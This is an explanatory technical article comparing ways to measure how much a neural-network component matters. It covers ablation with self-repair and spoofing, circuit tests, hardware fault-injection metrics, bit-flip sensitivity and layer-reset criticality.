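The direct effect of ablating the primary head is to reduce the margin by 2.5, which would flip the prediction. The backup restores 1.8, so the total loss is only 0.7 and the prediction doesn't flip. Margin loss is no better than the flip count here, because it is only 0.7 for a head that was contributing 2.5. Ablating each head separately reduces the margin by 0.7 and 0.2, which gives little indication that ablating both reduces it by 2.7.

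A total effect near zero can also mean that a component does nothing. The direct effect helps distinguish these cases, but it can't replace the total effect, because a component that only passes information to later heads has no direct effect, even if those heads rely on it.

### How researchers found self-repair

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the phenomenon widely known in 2023 with *The Hydra Effect*. The paper credits an earlier study of GPT-2 small with finding the first backup heads. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit and then its total effect, using resample ablation.

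On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to compensate. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

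This model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

McGrath and colleagues also found that some feed-forward blocks normally lowered the top token's logit, and lowered it less when an attention layer that raised it was ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several models, though its extent varied between heads. They traced part of it to this reduced suppression and part to normalisation, the rescaling step that can inflate logits after an ablation.

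Some of this apparent repair may be ordinary behaviour. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's internal state when nothing has been ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and the correction varied with the size of the earlier contribution. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

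Suppose that one layer adds 4 to a token's lead and the next always removes a quarter of it. Ablating the first layer has a direct effect of 4 but a total effect of 3, even though no backup component has compensated, because the next layer would have removed the other unit anyway. Here, the total effect is the better estimate of what the first layer contributed. Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the internal state rather than changes in the logits, so their figures don't show how much of the gap between direct and total effects this explains. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so it probably doesn't explain the backup heads there.

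### Searching for dormant backups

A backup that does nothing until it is needed is hard to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that it can be impossible using scores that measure one component at a time in the intact network. In their example, the network multiplies the backup's output by zero as long as the primary component is present. Ablating the backup or slightly changing its output therefore has no effect, so these scores can't distinguish it from an irrelevant component with the same activation.

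Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary components $S$. Let $v$ be the list of logit changes that an ablation causes, $p$ the clean probabilities and $\bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$ the average change. The size of the effect is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2\Big],$$

averaged over inputs, and for small changes this is about twice the KL divergence. The score of a candidate $u$ is the growth in its effect,

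$$\mathcal{E}(v_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(v_u),$$

where $v_{u \mid S}$ is the further change that ablating $u$ causes once $S$ has gone.

With two classes, $\mathcal{E}$ is $p(1-p)$ times the squared change in the margin. In the invented model, $p(1-p)$ is 0.105. Ablating the backup changes the margin by 0.2 if the primary head is present and by 2.0 if it isn't, so the score is $0.105 \times (2.0^2 - 0.2^2)$, or about 0.42. An irrelevant head scores zero. The score still depends on clean confidence through $p(1-p)$, but that factor is the same for every candidate on a given prompt.

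#### What the search found

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using prompts in which the model must choose the correct one of two names. Earlier researchers had identified three primary heads and eight backup heads for this task. In the clean run, the correct name led the other by 2.57 on average.

| Heads ablated | Drop in the lead | Sum of the drops from ablating each head alone |
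|---|---|---|
| 3 primary | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

The three primary heads directly contributed 2.52 to the lead in the clean run, but ablating them reduced the lead by only 0.28. The eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so about half of the compensation came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups.

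To check that the model was using the backups' response, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the backups at their clean outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57.

They then ranked all 141 non-primary heads by their score. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941 for picking out the documented backups, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as the primary ones, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Fixing the normalisation at its clean values raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the main cause.

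Although the AUC was 0.941, the first eight places in the list contained only four of the eight backups, and the first twenty contained about six. Single ablation put none of them in its first twenty. A much simpler method, which looks for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the primary heads, reached an AUC of 0.93 without ablating anything. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that examine each component separately.

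The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across twelve test cases, the score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, Gong and colleagues measured the additional damage from ablating the ten highest-ranked heads together with the primary ones. The heads their method selected caused more damage than randomly selected heads on all eight models, but ordinary single ablation did better on three. The method also requires the user to supply the primary components.

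The drop in accuracy was a poor guide to which heads were backups. Ablating the primary heads and the documented backups left the model with 71.4% accuracy. When Gong and colleagues replaced the backups with eight heads chosen by a gradient-based ranking, accuracy fell to 18.0%, but the changes in the lead matched those from the documented ablation less closely than with any other selection they compared.

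### Unimportant or replaceable?

GPT-2's three primary heads supply most of the correct name's lead in the clean run, so an explanation of how the model normally picks the name has to include them. But the model can still mostly do the task without them. Their direct effect is the better evidence of importance if that means how much they contribute, while their small total effect is the right evidence if it means how much the model needs them.

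The absence of a flip is therefore the right result if the question is whether the answer would survive the loss of one component. Someone compressing the model could reasonably remove the primary heads on these prompts, as long as the backups stay. But it isn't safe to delete several components together just because ablating each one alone flipped no predictions.

Replaceability also depends on the inputs. Gong and colleagues measured the backups' response on prompts about names, and the same heads might not take over on other text. A small total effect combined with a large direct effect supports little more than the conclusion that a component is replaceable on the task tested, with the other components intact.

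### What the substitute removes and what it adds

Self-repair usually makes a component look less important than its contribution. The value that replaces its output can have the opposite effect.

The usual substitute values don't all remove the same information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove what varies between the inputs in a dataset and keep what is constant. If the next word is a name in every prompt, a head's average output may still carry that information to later layers. Zero ablation removes it too, so a flip from "Mary" to "the" may mean only that the model no longer has the information that a name comes next. A flip from "Mary" to "John" is more informative about how the model chooses between names.

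Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a substitute value can harm a prediction. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts misleading information. This can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training, where they may behave erratically.

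Each substitute can spoof in its own way:

- Zero may be far from anything the component produces. If its output always lies between 9 and 11, later layers have never had to work with 0.
- The mean may be unfamiliar too. A component that outputs either 0 or 10 has a mean of 5, which it never produces.
- A resampled value is one the component really does produce, but it belongs to another input and may contradict what the other components are reporting about this one.

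To illustrate the last case, suppose the correct name is "Mary" for half the prompts in a test set and "John" for the other half. One component adds 2 to the correct name's lead and the rest of the network adds 1, so every clean margin is 3. The component's output, measured as a push towards "Mary", is +2 on the "Mary" prompts and −2 on the "John" prompts, so its mean is zero.

| Substitute | Margin after ablation | Flip rate | Mean margin loss | Mean KL divergence (nats) |
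|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (here also zero) | 1 on every prompt | 0% | 2 | 0.17 |
| Resample | 3 or −1, equally often | 50% | 2 | 0.54 |

With the mean, the network loses the component's evidence but still gets every answer right. A resampled value supports the wrong name half the time and flips the prediction whenever it does, so every flip comes from false evidence that the ablation inserted. Mean margin loss is the same in both rows because false evidence on some runs cancels correct evidence on others. The losses match only because everything after the component is addition here. In a real network, later layers may respond quite differently to +2 and −2, and the average margin loss can then depend on the substitute too. KL divergence depends on the substitute even in this simple case.

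### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm. Let $M(X)$ be the intact network's output on input $X$, and $M_A(X, a)$ its output when component $A$ is fixed at the value $a$. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs that represents the task and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent.

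No substitute that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. For other constants, this is true by definition. A random substitute, as in resample ablation, is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is the average of theirs and can't be lower than the best constant's. Since the best constant already carries no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

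They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and feed-forward block on prompts that require choosing a name. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so this should cause little spoofing.

| Substitute | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
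|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, most of a typical component's score under the three usual methods is unrelated to the information the component carried. Zero ablation also often ranks components differently from the reference, as the correlation of 0.590 shows, which would not happen if every score were inflated by the same factor. The reference is also imperfect, because its output still depends on the original prompt and may reveal useful information about it.

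Optimal ablation minimises average loss, so the optimal constant need not cause the fewest flips. The constant also depends on the chosen inputs. If the correct answer to every prompt were "Mary", the best constant could make the model more likely to predict "Mary", and a useful component would appear unimportant. Li and Janson measure how well the model could have performed without the component. That includes any help from backups, so optimal ablation reduces spoofing but does not remove self-repair.

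### Circuit results under different ablations

The choice of substitute has also affected claims about circuits, which are sets of components and connections thought to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. If the task is to choose between two names, they may measure how much of the correct name's lead over the other remains. If the lead is 4 in the full model and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit recovers 75% of the lead.

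Miller and colleagues examined this test in 2024, using three published circuits. They listed six choices an experimenter must make, including the substitute value, the token positions to ablate, and whether to cut a component's whole output or only its connections to particular later components. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices. The scores were highly sensitive to them, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the scores partly reflect the experimenter's method. For example, it is harder for a circuit to perform well when the outputs of all other components are set to zero than when they are set to their averages.

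In a more recent study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and scored the top-1 prediction after ablating each circuit. With zero ablation, when circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method of selecting components, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

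This makes it unlikely that unfamiliar zeros produced the result. They also compared two circuits ablated in the same way, so damage common to both partly cancels, which doesn't happen when measuring the share of behaviour that a single circuit recovers. Gong and colleagues' before-and-after comparison benefits similarly. Its AUC ranged only from 0.941 to 0.974 across substitute values, while the AUC of single ablation ranged from 0.603 to 0.753.

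The method of selecting components mattered much more in Li and Subramani's experiments. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### What a graded measure corrects

Margin loss has no threshold, so it can detect a drop of 0.28 from a lead of 2.57 even if no answer changes. Averaging it over several resampled values can also cancel some of the false evidence that would otherwise show up as flips.

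No output measure can recover a contribution that a backup has already replaced, separate deletion from spoofing within a single ablated run, or correct for code that ablates the wrong numbers. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating one set of three random heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.295, slightly more than the 0.284 from ablating the three primary heads. Margin loss would rank the two sets about equally, although the primary heads directly supplied nearly all of the lead.

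A surprisingly low score may be due to self-repair, which a researcher can test by measuring the direct effect or by ablating the component together with suspected backups. A surprisingly high score may be due to spoofing, which a researcher can test by repeating the ablation with another substitute value, preferably an optimal one. An ordinary score may also be unreliable, because self-repair and spoofing usually shift the score in opposite directions and can cancel out.

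## Hardware fault injection: counting misclassifications or measuring loss

Engineers who design reliable hardware also disturb a network one part at a time and check whether its answer changes. They simulate hardware errors to find the parts where a real error would do the most damage, so they can protect those first.

A particle of radiation that strikes a memory cell can flip a stored bit. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one such error in a month. Doing every computation twice and comparing the results would catch most errors, but it doubles the work. Protecting only some parts of the network adds less work, but it requires ranking the parts by importance.

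### How fault injection works

The engineer runs the intact network on an input and records the output, then corrupts one value, such as a stored weight or a neuron's output. The engineer runs the network again on the same input and compares the two outputs. This resembles ablation, except that the corrupted value should look like one a real error would produce. If that value misleads later layers, the effect counts as part of the damage, whereas in an ablation it would be the unwanted side effect that Li and Janson call spoofing.

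The size of the disturbance depends on which bit changes, as Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) illustrate in *Terminal Brain Damage*. A computer stores 0.15625 as $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$, with separate groups of bits for the 1.25 and the exponent. Inverting a low-order bit of the 1.25 can change the number to 0.15625828. Inverting the highest bit of the exponent changes it to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, or about $5 \times 10^{37}$. Engineers call an inverted bit a "bit flip", which may or may not cause a flip of the top-1 prediction.

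### Why engineers count decisions

For a safety engineer, a flipped prediction is often the failure itself, whereas for researchers studying how a network works, it is indirect evidence of a component's contribution. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a truck but calls it a bird after a single hardware error. A car that relied on this classifier might not brake. If the error had only lowered the confidence in "truck" from 0.95 to 0.6, a car that uses just the top class would still have braked.

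Safety standards also limit how often a system may fail, so engineers need a probability of failure. Li and colleagues calculate the failure rate as

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_c R \times S_c \times P_c,$$

where $R$ is the rate of errors per megabit of storage, $S_c$ is the size of component $c$, and $P_c$ is the probability that an error there changes the answer. They estimate $R$ at 20.49 errors per megabit in a billion hours. A 2-megabit buffer in which 1% of errors cause a flip therefore adds about 0.41 failures per billion hours. The standard for road vehicles suggests a limit of 10 for the whole chip. A flip rate can go straight into this formula, but an average change in loss can't.

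A flip rate depends on clean margins, but this isn't a problem when estimating the risk of misclassification from hardware faults, because that risk depends on them too. The estimate is valid only if the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Counting flips also gives every wrong answer the same weight, however harmful it is. Mistaking a truck for a van probably wouldn't stop a car from braking, but it counts as much as mistaking the truck for a bird.

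### Graded definitions of a silent error

Engineers call an error that changes the output without a crash or warning a silent data corruption, or SDC. In an ordinary program, any difference in the output counts. Li and colleagues argued that this would be misleading for a classifier, which produces a ranked list of classes, and defined four kinds:

- **SDC-1:** the top class differs from the clean run's.
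- **SDC-5:** the new top class was not among the clean run's top five.
- **SDC-10%:** the top class's confidence changes by more than 10% of its clean value.
- **SDC-20%:** the top class's confidence changes by more than 20% of its clean value.

They consider SDC-1 the most critical because later processing typically uses only the top class. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes a simpler distinction, calling an error tolerable if the output changes but the classification doesn't, and critical if the classification changes. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) uses "safe" and "critical" for the same outcomes.

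In the invented classifier from the first section, ablating component B lowered the confidence in "cat" from 0.574 to 0.402, a fall of 30%. A hardware error with the same effect would count as SDC-10% and SDC-20%, but not as SDC-1.

Li and colleagues simulated errors in chips running four image classifiers. For the three classifiers with 1,000 classes, the different SDC definitions gave nearly the same error rates. Their explanation is that when an error changes the top class, the new one usually comes from outside the old top five and has a very different confidence. The fourth had only ten classes, and its error rates depended on the definition. Few errors counted as SDC-5, but many changed the confidence by more than 10% or 20%.

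#### Errors that overwhelm the margin

The errors that caused flips were often very large. In AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes, 80% of the corrupted values that caused a flip lay outside their layer's normal range, compared with about 10% of the harmless ones. An error this large can probably overcome almost any clean margin, so flip rates should depend less on near ties than they do under small disturbances.

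In a later study, *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe tested networks that assign a class to every pixel of a road scene, and measured the share of pixels whose class changed. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. Inverting the highest exponent bit of a positive bias makes it so large that the network assigns the corresponding class to every pixel. If the same bit is inverted in a negative bias, the network never assigns that class.

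The clean class frequencies are then enough to predict how many pixels will change, without using the clean margins. If a class covers 45% of the pixels and its bias becomes hugely positive, the other 55% change. Averaged over the six classes, this calculation predicted that 37% of pixels would change in one network, 67% in a second and 52% in a third. The experiments gave 34%, 70% and 53%.

### HarDNN

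*HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) compared flips with a graded measure. It ranked feature maps, the grids of numbers that an image classifier's filters produce, in eleven combinations of network and dataset. It defines a feature map's vulnerability as the probability that an error arises there, multiplied by the probability that such an error flips the prediction. It takes the first probability to be the feature map's share of the network's arithmetic. A feature map with 2% of the arithmetic and a flip rate of 0.5% is therefore twice as vulnerable as one with 0.5% of the arithmetic and a flip rate of 1%.

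They estimated the second probability by injecting errors and counting how many caused a misclassification, which they call a mismatch. This count is their "oracle", the standard for judging other metrics, because applications typically use only the top class.

Mahmoud and colleagues count a mismatch when the corrupted run's prediction differs from the dataset's label, rather than from the clean prediction. This would normally count misclassifications instead of flips, but they first removed every image that the intact network misclassified. For the remaining images, the label and the clean prediction were the same, so every mismatch was also a flip.

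Removing those images may make the mismatch rates too low. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, at least in language models. If the same is true here, the remaining images produce fewer near ties than images in normal use would.

#### The loss-based metric

The alternative metric is the average change in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

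$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}_i\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss after the $i$-th of $N$ injected errors. If "cat" is the correct class in the invented example, the clean loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.555$. Ablating component A raises it by 0.273, and ablating component B raises it by 0.356. This metric ranks B first, although only A caused a flip.

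On AlexNet, Mahmoud and colleagues injected between 64 and 12,288 errors into each feature map and used the mismatch scores at 12,288 as the reference. The mismatch and loss scores both approached the reference as the number of errors grew, but the loss scores did so faster. AlexNet's ImageNet version has 1,152 feature maps, so the reference required about 14 million injected errors.

To compare two sets of scores, they plotted the share of total vulnerability covered as more feature maps were protected, then measured the average distance between the two curves. By this measure, the loss scores from 256 errors per feature map on ResNet50, a larger classifier, were within 0.002 of those from 2,048. They describe this as a tenfold saving, though the number of errors fell by a factor of eight. The comparison shows that the loss scores had stabilized, but not that they agreed with the scores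 based on prediction flips.

In another test, they computed each metric on one set of images and compared it with a baseline from a separate set. They had changed the baseline to the loss, which gave that metric an advantage. The average distance was 0.004 for the loss and 0.006 for mismatches, so the loss seemed to outperform the oracle. A small distance means that protecting the top feature maps on either list would prevent about the same share of failures, even if the two rankings aren't identical.

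The two metrics may agree partly because cross-entropy has no upper limit. An error that leaves the correct class with a probability of one in ten billion contributes about 23 nats, as much as 230 errors that each change the loss by 0.1. The errors that cause flips can therefore account for most of the average loss.

Replacing a neuron's output with a random value caused more mismatches overall than inverting one bit, but each feature map's share of the total vulnerability stayed nearly the same. In ablation studies, by contrast, the choice of substitute value can change the ranking of components considerably.

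### How many runs a rare flip needs

Ranking components by counting flips is slow because flips are rare. In a 2025 retrospective on their earlier work, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues collected results for a range of image networks. In most cases, 0.1% to 1.6% of injected errors changed the output.

Suppose that an engineer injects 100 errors into a component and sees no flips. If the true flip rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

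$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.030.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 3%, which is more than the typical rate for a whole network. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ runs with no flips. A two-sided 95% interval extends to 3.6%.

| Runs without a flip | Upper 95% limit on the true flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
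| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 12,288 | 0.024% |

The first row applies to Sharma's aircraft features. Suppressing each feature in 50 cases caused no flips, but that doesn't rule out a true flip rate of nearly 6% for any one feature.

Ranking two components takes more runs than setting a limit for one. If their true flip rates are 0.3% and 0.6%, an engineer needs about 7,800 runs on each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A graded measure can need fewer runs because it also uses those in which the output changed but the top-1 prediction did not.

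These calculations assume that runs are independent, but repeated tests on the same inputs are not. Each experiment in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) used 100 images with 100 random errors per image, which gives 10,000 runs but only 100 clean margins. If most flips occur on a few images with small margins, the result depends heavily on which images were sampled, and a binomial interval based on 10,000 runs will be too narrow.

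#### Choosing the number of runs

The study of road scenes used a standard formula for the number of errors to inject into each layer. For a large layer, it simplifies to

$$n \approx \frac{t^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2},$$

where $e$ is the acceptable margin of error and $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues assumed the worst case, $p = 0.5$, and set $e$ to 2.5 percentage points, which gives about 1,540 errors per layer. This is enough for a layer where half the errors cause failures. For a layer with a true rate of 0.5%, the actual margin of error would be about 0.35 points, so the estimate would be too rough to separate it from a layer with a rate of 0.7%.

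Larger samples are practical for a few components. In *TensorFI* (2020), a tool for injecting errors, most experiments with 10,000 errors took three to four hours. Testing thousands of feature maps this way would take years on one machine.

*TreeFI* (2026) reduces the number of runs by grouping a layer's values into ranges that respond similarly to an inverted bit, then injecting more errors into the ranges that matter most for estimating the failure rate. Suppose that only one of the 32 bits in a number can cause flips, and does so 20% of the time. The overall flip rate is 0.625%. If an engineer spreads 3,200 errors evenly over the bits, only 100 of them test the bit that can cause flips. Injecting all 3,200 into that bit and weighting the result by 1/32 gives a more precise estimate from the same number of errors. An engineer could divide the inputs by clean margin in the same way, and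 would also learn how the flip rate depends on the margin.

### A score that combines confidence and flips

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, propose a score that uses both kinds of evidence. Their method, the Neurons' Criticality Analysis, sets the weights of one filter to zero and reruns the classifier, so it is closer to ablation than to simulating a corrupted bit. Let $p_i$ be the clean confidence in the correct class, $p'_i$ the confidence in it after the change, and $p'_j$ the confidence in another class $j$ that wins instead. The criticality is

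$$
C = \begin{cases}
p_i - p'_i & \text{if class } i \text{ still wins and the drop is at least } \tau,\\
1/(1-p'_j) & \text{if class } j \text{ wins with } p'_j < 0.5,\\
2 & \text{if class } j \text{ wins with } p'_j \ge 0.5,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $\tau$ lets an engineer ignore small drops in confidence. A misclassification always scores between 1 and 2, while a drop in confidence without a misclassification scores less than 1. For the invented photograph of a cat, component A scores $1/(1-0.483) = 1.93$ and component B scores $0.574 - 0.402 = 0.17$. The score can rank components that cause no flips, but a flip still makes a large difference to the score.

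Diviš and Hrúz tested four ImageNet classifiers on 150 images from each of two classes, "street sign" and "mountain bike". Several filters in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 scored above 1, which is possible only if an image is misclassified. Removing the most critical filters substantially lowered the accuracy of these two networks, while VGG16 and ResNet50V2 remained accurate. Diviš and Hrúz measured accuracy on the same images they had used to find the critical filters, so these results are a weak test of the ranking.

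### Thresholds on accuracy

Hong and colleagues judged each parameter by its effect on a whole test set instead of on single inputs. They inverted its bits one at a time and calculated the relative accuracy drop,

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A parameter counts as vulnerable if flipping just one of its bits can cause a drop of more than 0.1. The study tested 19 image classifiers, using samples of bits, parameters and images for the larger ones. In most of the 19, between 40% and 50% of the parameters were vulnerable.

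Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that only about 1% of random errors change an answer, because they studied attackers, who can look for the worst bit, while radiation strikes at random. If half of all parameters have exactly one damaging bit out of 32, only one random error in 64 will hit such a bit. A component that is critical for security can therefore be fairly safe from radiation.

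Like a flip count, the criterion has a threshold, so it doesn't distinguish a parameter that lowers accuracy by 9% from one that has no effect, or one that lowers it by 11% from one that destroys the network. The threshold is also relative to the intact network's accuracy. It is 9.6 percentage points for a digit classifier with 95.7% accuracy, but 5.1 points for AlexNet, which classified 51% of the sampled ImageNet images correctly.

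#### Which bits can go unprotected

In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked how many low-order bits can go without error correction. They tested 16 models, including language models, image generators and image classifiers. In their main test, they inverted the same bit position in every number in a chosen part of the model. For classifiers, they considered a position safe if accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point, and set equivalent limits for other tasks.

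In the most sensitive models, errors were safe in the lowest 6 bits of one 16-bit format, the lowest 4 bits of another, and the lowest 15 bits of a 32-bit format. Damage often rose suddenly just above the safe bits. With errors in 1% of the numbers, one image classifier's accuracy was 80.3% when the errors were in the highest safe bit, 76.3% when they were one bit higher, and 73.4% when they were two bits higher.

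They checked two of the classifiers with McNemar's test, which compares two runs on the same inputs. The test uses only the inputs that are right in one run and wrong in the other, to determine whether changes from right to wrong are more common than the reverse. Because they tested 16 or 32 bit positions at once, they used a stricter significance level. Only the exponent and sign bits had a significant effect.

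Pairing the runs makes the test more sensitive to a change in accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many predictions flip. Suppose an error makes 50 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct out of 5,000. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. Testing 16 bit positions lowers the required level to 0.05/16, or about 0.003, so the change in accuracy isn't significant and the bit can be treated as safe for accuracy, even though at least 80 predictions flipped.

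### The missing breakdown by clean confidence

None of these studies appears to sort its results by clean confidence, although several restrict their inputs in ways that affect that confidence. Diviš and Hrúz used only images with a clean confidence above 0.8, which guarantees a margin of at least 1.4 nats. The misclassifications they found therefore didn't come from near ties. However, their scores don't measure how the same filters affect less confident predictions.

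*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), on detecting anomalies in satellite data, reports two SDC rates for each model. One uses the same set of correctly classified samples for every model, and the other uses all the samples that the given model classified correctly. Using the same set makes comparisons fairer, but the models can still have different margins on those samples.

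The margin does appear in one of the quick estimates that Mahmoud and colleagues tested as substitutes for injecting errors. It assumes that independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ hits every number $a$ in a feature map $F$. If $g_j$ is the winner's lead over class $j$, then for small noise

$$P(\text{flip}) \le \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j \frac{\sum_{a \in F} (\partial g_j/\partial a)^2}{g_j^2}\right].$$

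The numerator measures how strongly the feature map affects the lead, and the denominator is the square of the lead. If sensitivity is equal, an image with a lead of 0.1 contributes 400 times as much as an image with a lead of 2. A few near ties can therefore determine a feature map's score.

This estimate was less accurate than averaging the size of the loss gradient over the feature map, the best of the six quick methods. That method's average distance from the baseline was still 0.067, compared with 0.004 for measuring the loss after real injections. The noise formula may have done poorly because it emphasizes near ties, or because a single corrupted value is very different from small, independent noise.

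## Criticality scores based on resets, distances and predicted effects

Ablation and fault injection replace values in a trained network with zeros, averages or errors. Another method resets a layer to the random weights it had before training. If the reset does no harm, the network doesn't depend on what that layer learned.

### Resetting one layer

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset individual layers of trained image classifiers. They either restored a layer's initial weights or gave it fresh random weights from the same distribution, while the other layers kept their trained weights. They then measured the test error without retraining, and called the layer critical if the error rose and ambient if the rise was negligible. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast between the two groups was sharp.

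One of their networks classified handwritten digits with three hidden layers. Only the first layer was very sensitive to being reset to its initial weights. Giving any layer fresh random weights, however, reduced accuracy to chance, probably because the other layers had adapted during training to the output of the initial weights and couldn't use the output of new ones.

An ambient layer may still be necessary to the network, because restoring its initial weights removes only what the layer learned in training, whereas ablation removes its output.

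Resets did less damage in ResNets, where each block adds its result to its input, so a reset block still passes the input on. In a 152-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, resetting one block raised the error from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on the harder ImageNet, the error rose from 34.74% to 38.54%. Both averages leave out the first block of each stage, which does not pass its input on directly.

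Networks did not perform well when all their ambient layers were reset together, although the deepest ResNet tolerated resetting a different selection of about half its layers much better. Resetting one layer at a time can therefore understate its importance because the other layers are still intact, much as backup heads can make an ablated head look unimportant.

Clean confidence affects the "critical" and "ambient" labels differently. If resetting a layer reduces accuracy to chance, the layer is clearly critical, because the damage was large enough to overcome almost any margin. But if a reset lowered every margin from 5 to 1, the test error would not change, and the layer would count as ambient.

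### How far a module can move back

A full reset is a single, drastic change. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, measured how far a module, here one convolutional or linear layer, can move towards its initial weights before performance suffers. They mixed the initial weights $\theta^0$ with the final weights $\theta^F$:

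$$\theta^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta^0 + \alpha\,\theta^F .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module is fully trained, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is fully reset. They also added random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the mixed weights, to test whether the network tolerates small errors around that point. The criticality of the module is

$$\mu = \min_{0 \le \alpha,\,\sigma \le 1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta^F-\theta^0\|^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; \text{average training error} \le \varepsilon\right\},$$

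where the average is over the noise and the other modules keep their trained weights. The numerator is the squared distance that remains between the module and its starting point. A module has a low score if it can go most of the way back and still tolerate a lot of noise.

Suppose training moved the weights of two modules by a distance of 10 each. The best setting for one is $\alpha = 0.2$ with noise of 0.1, which gives a score of $(0.2 \times 10 / 0.1)^2 = 400$. The other must stay at $\alpha = 0.9$ and tolerates noise of only 0.05, which gives a score of 32,400. The distance alone would not distinguish them, and Zhang and colleagues and Chatterji and colleagues found that it fails to identify critical layers in real networks.

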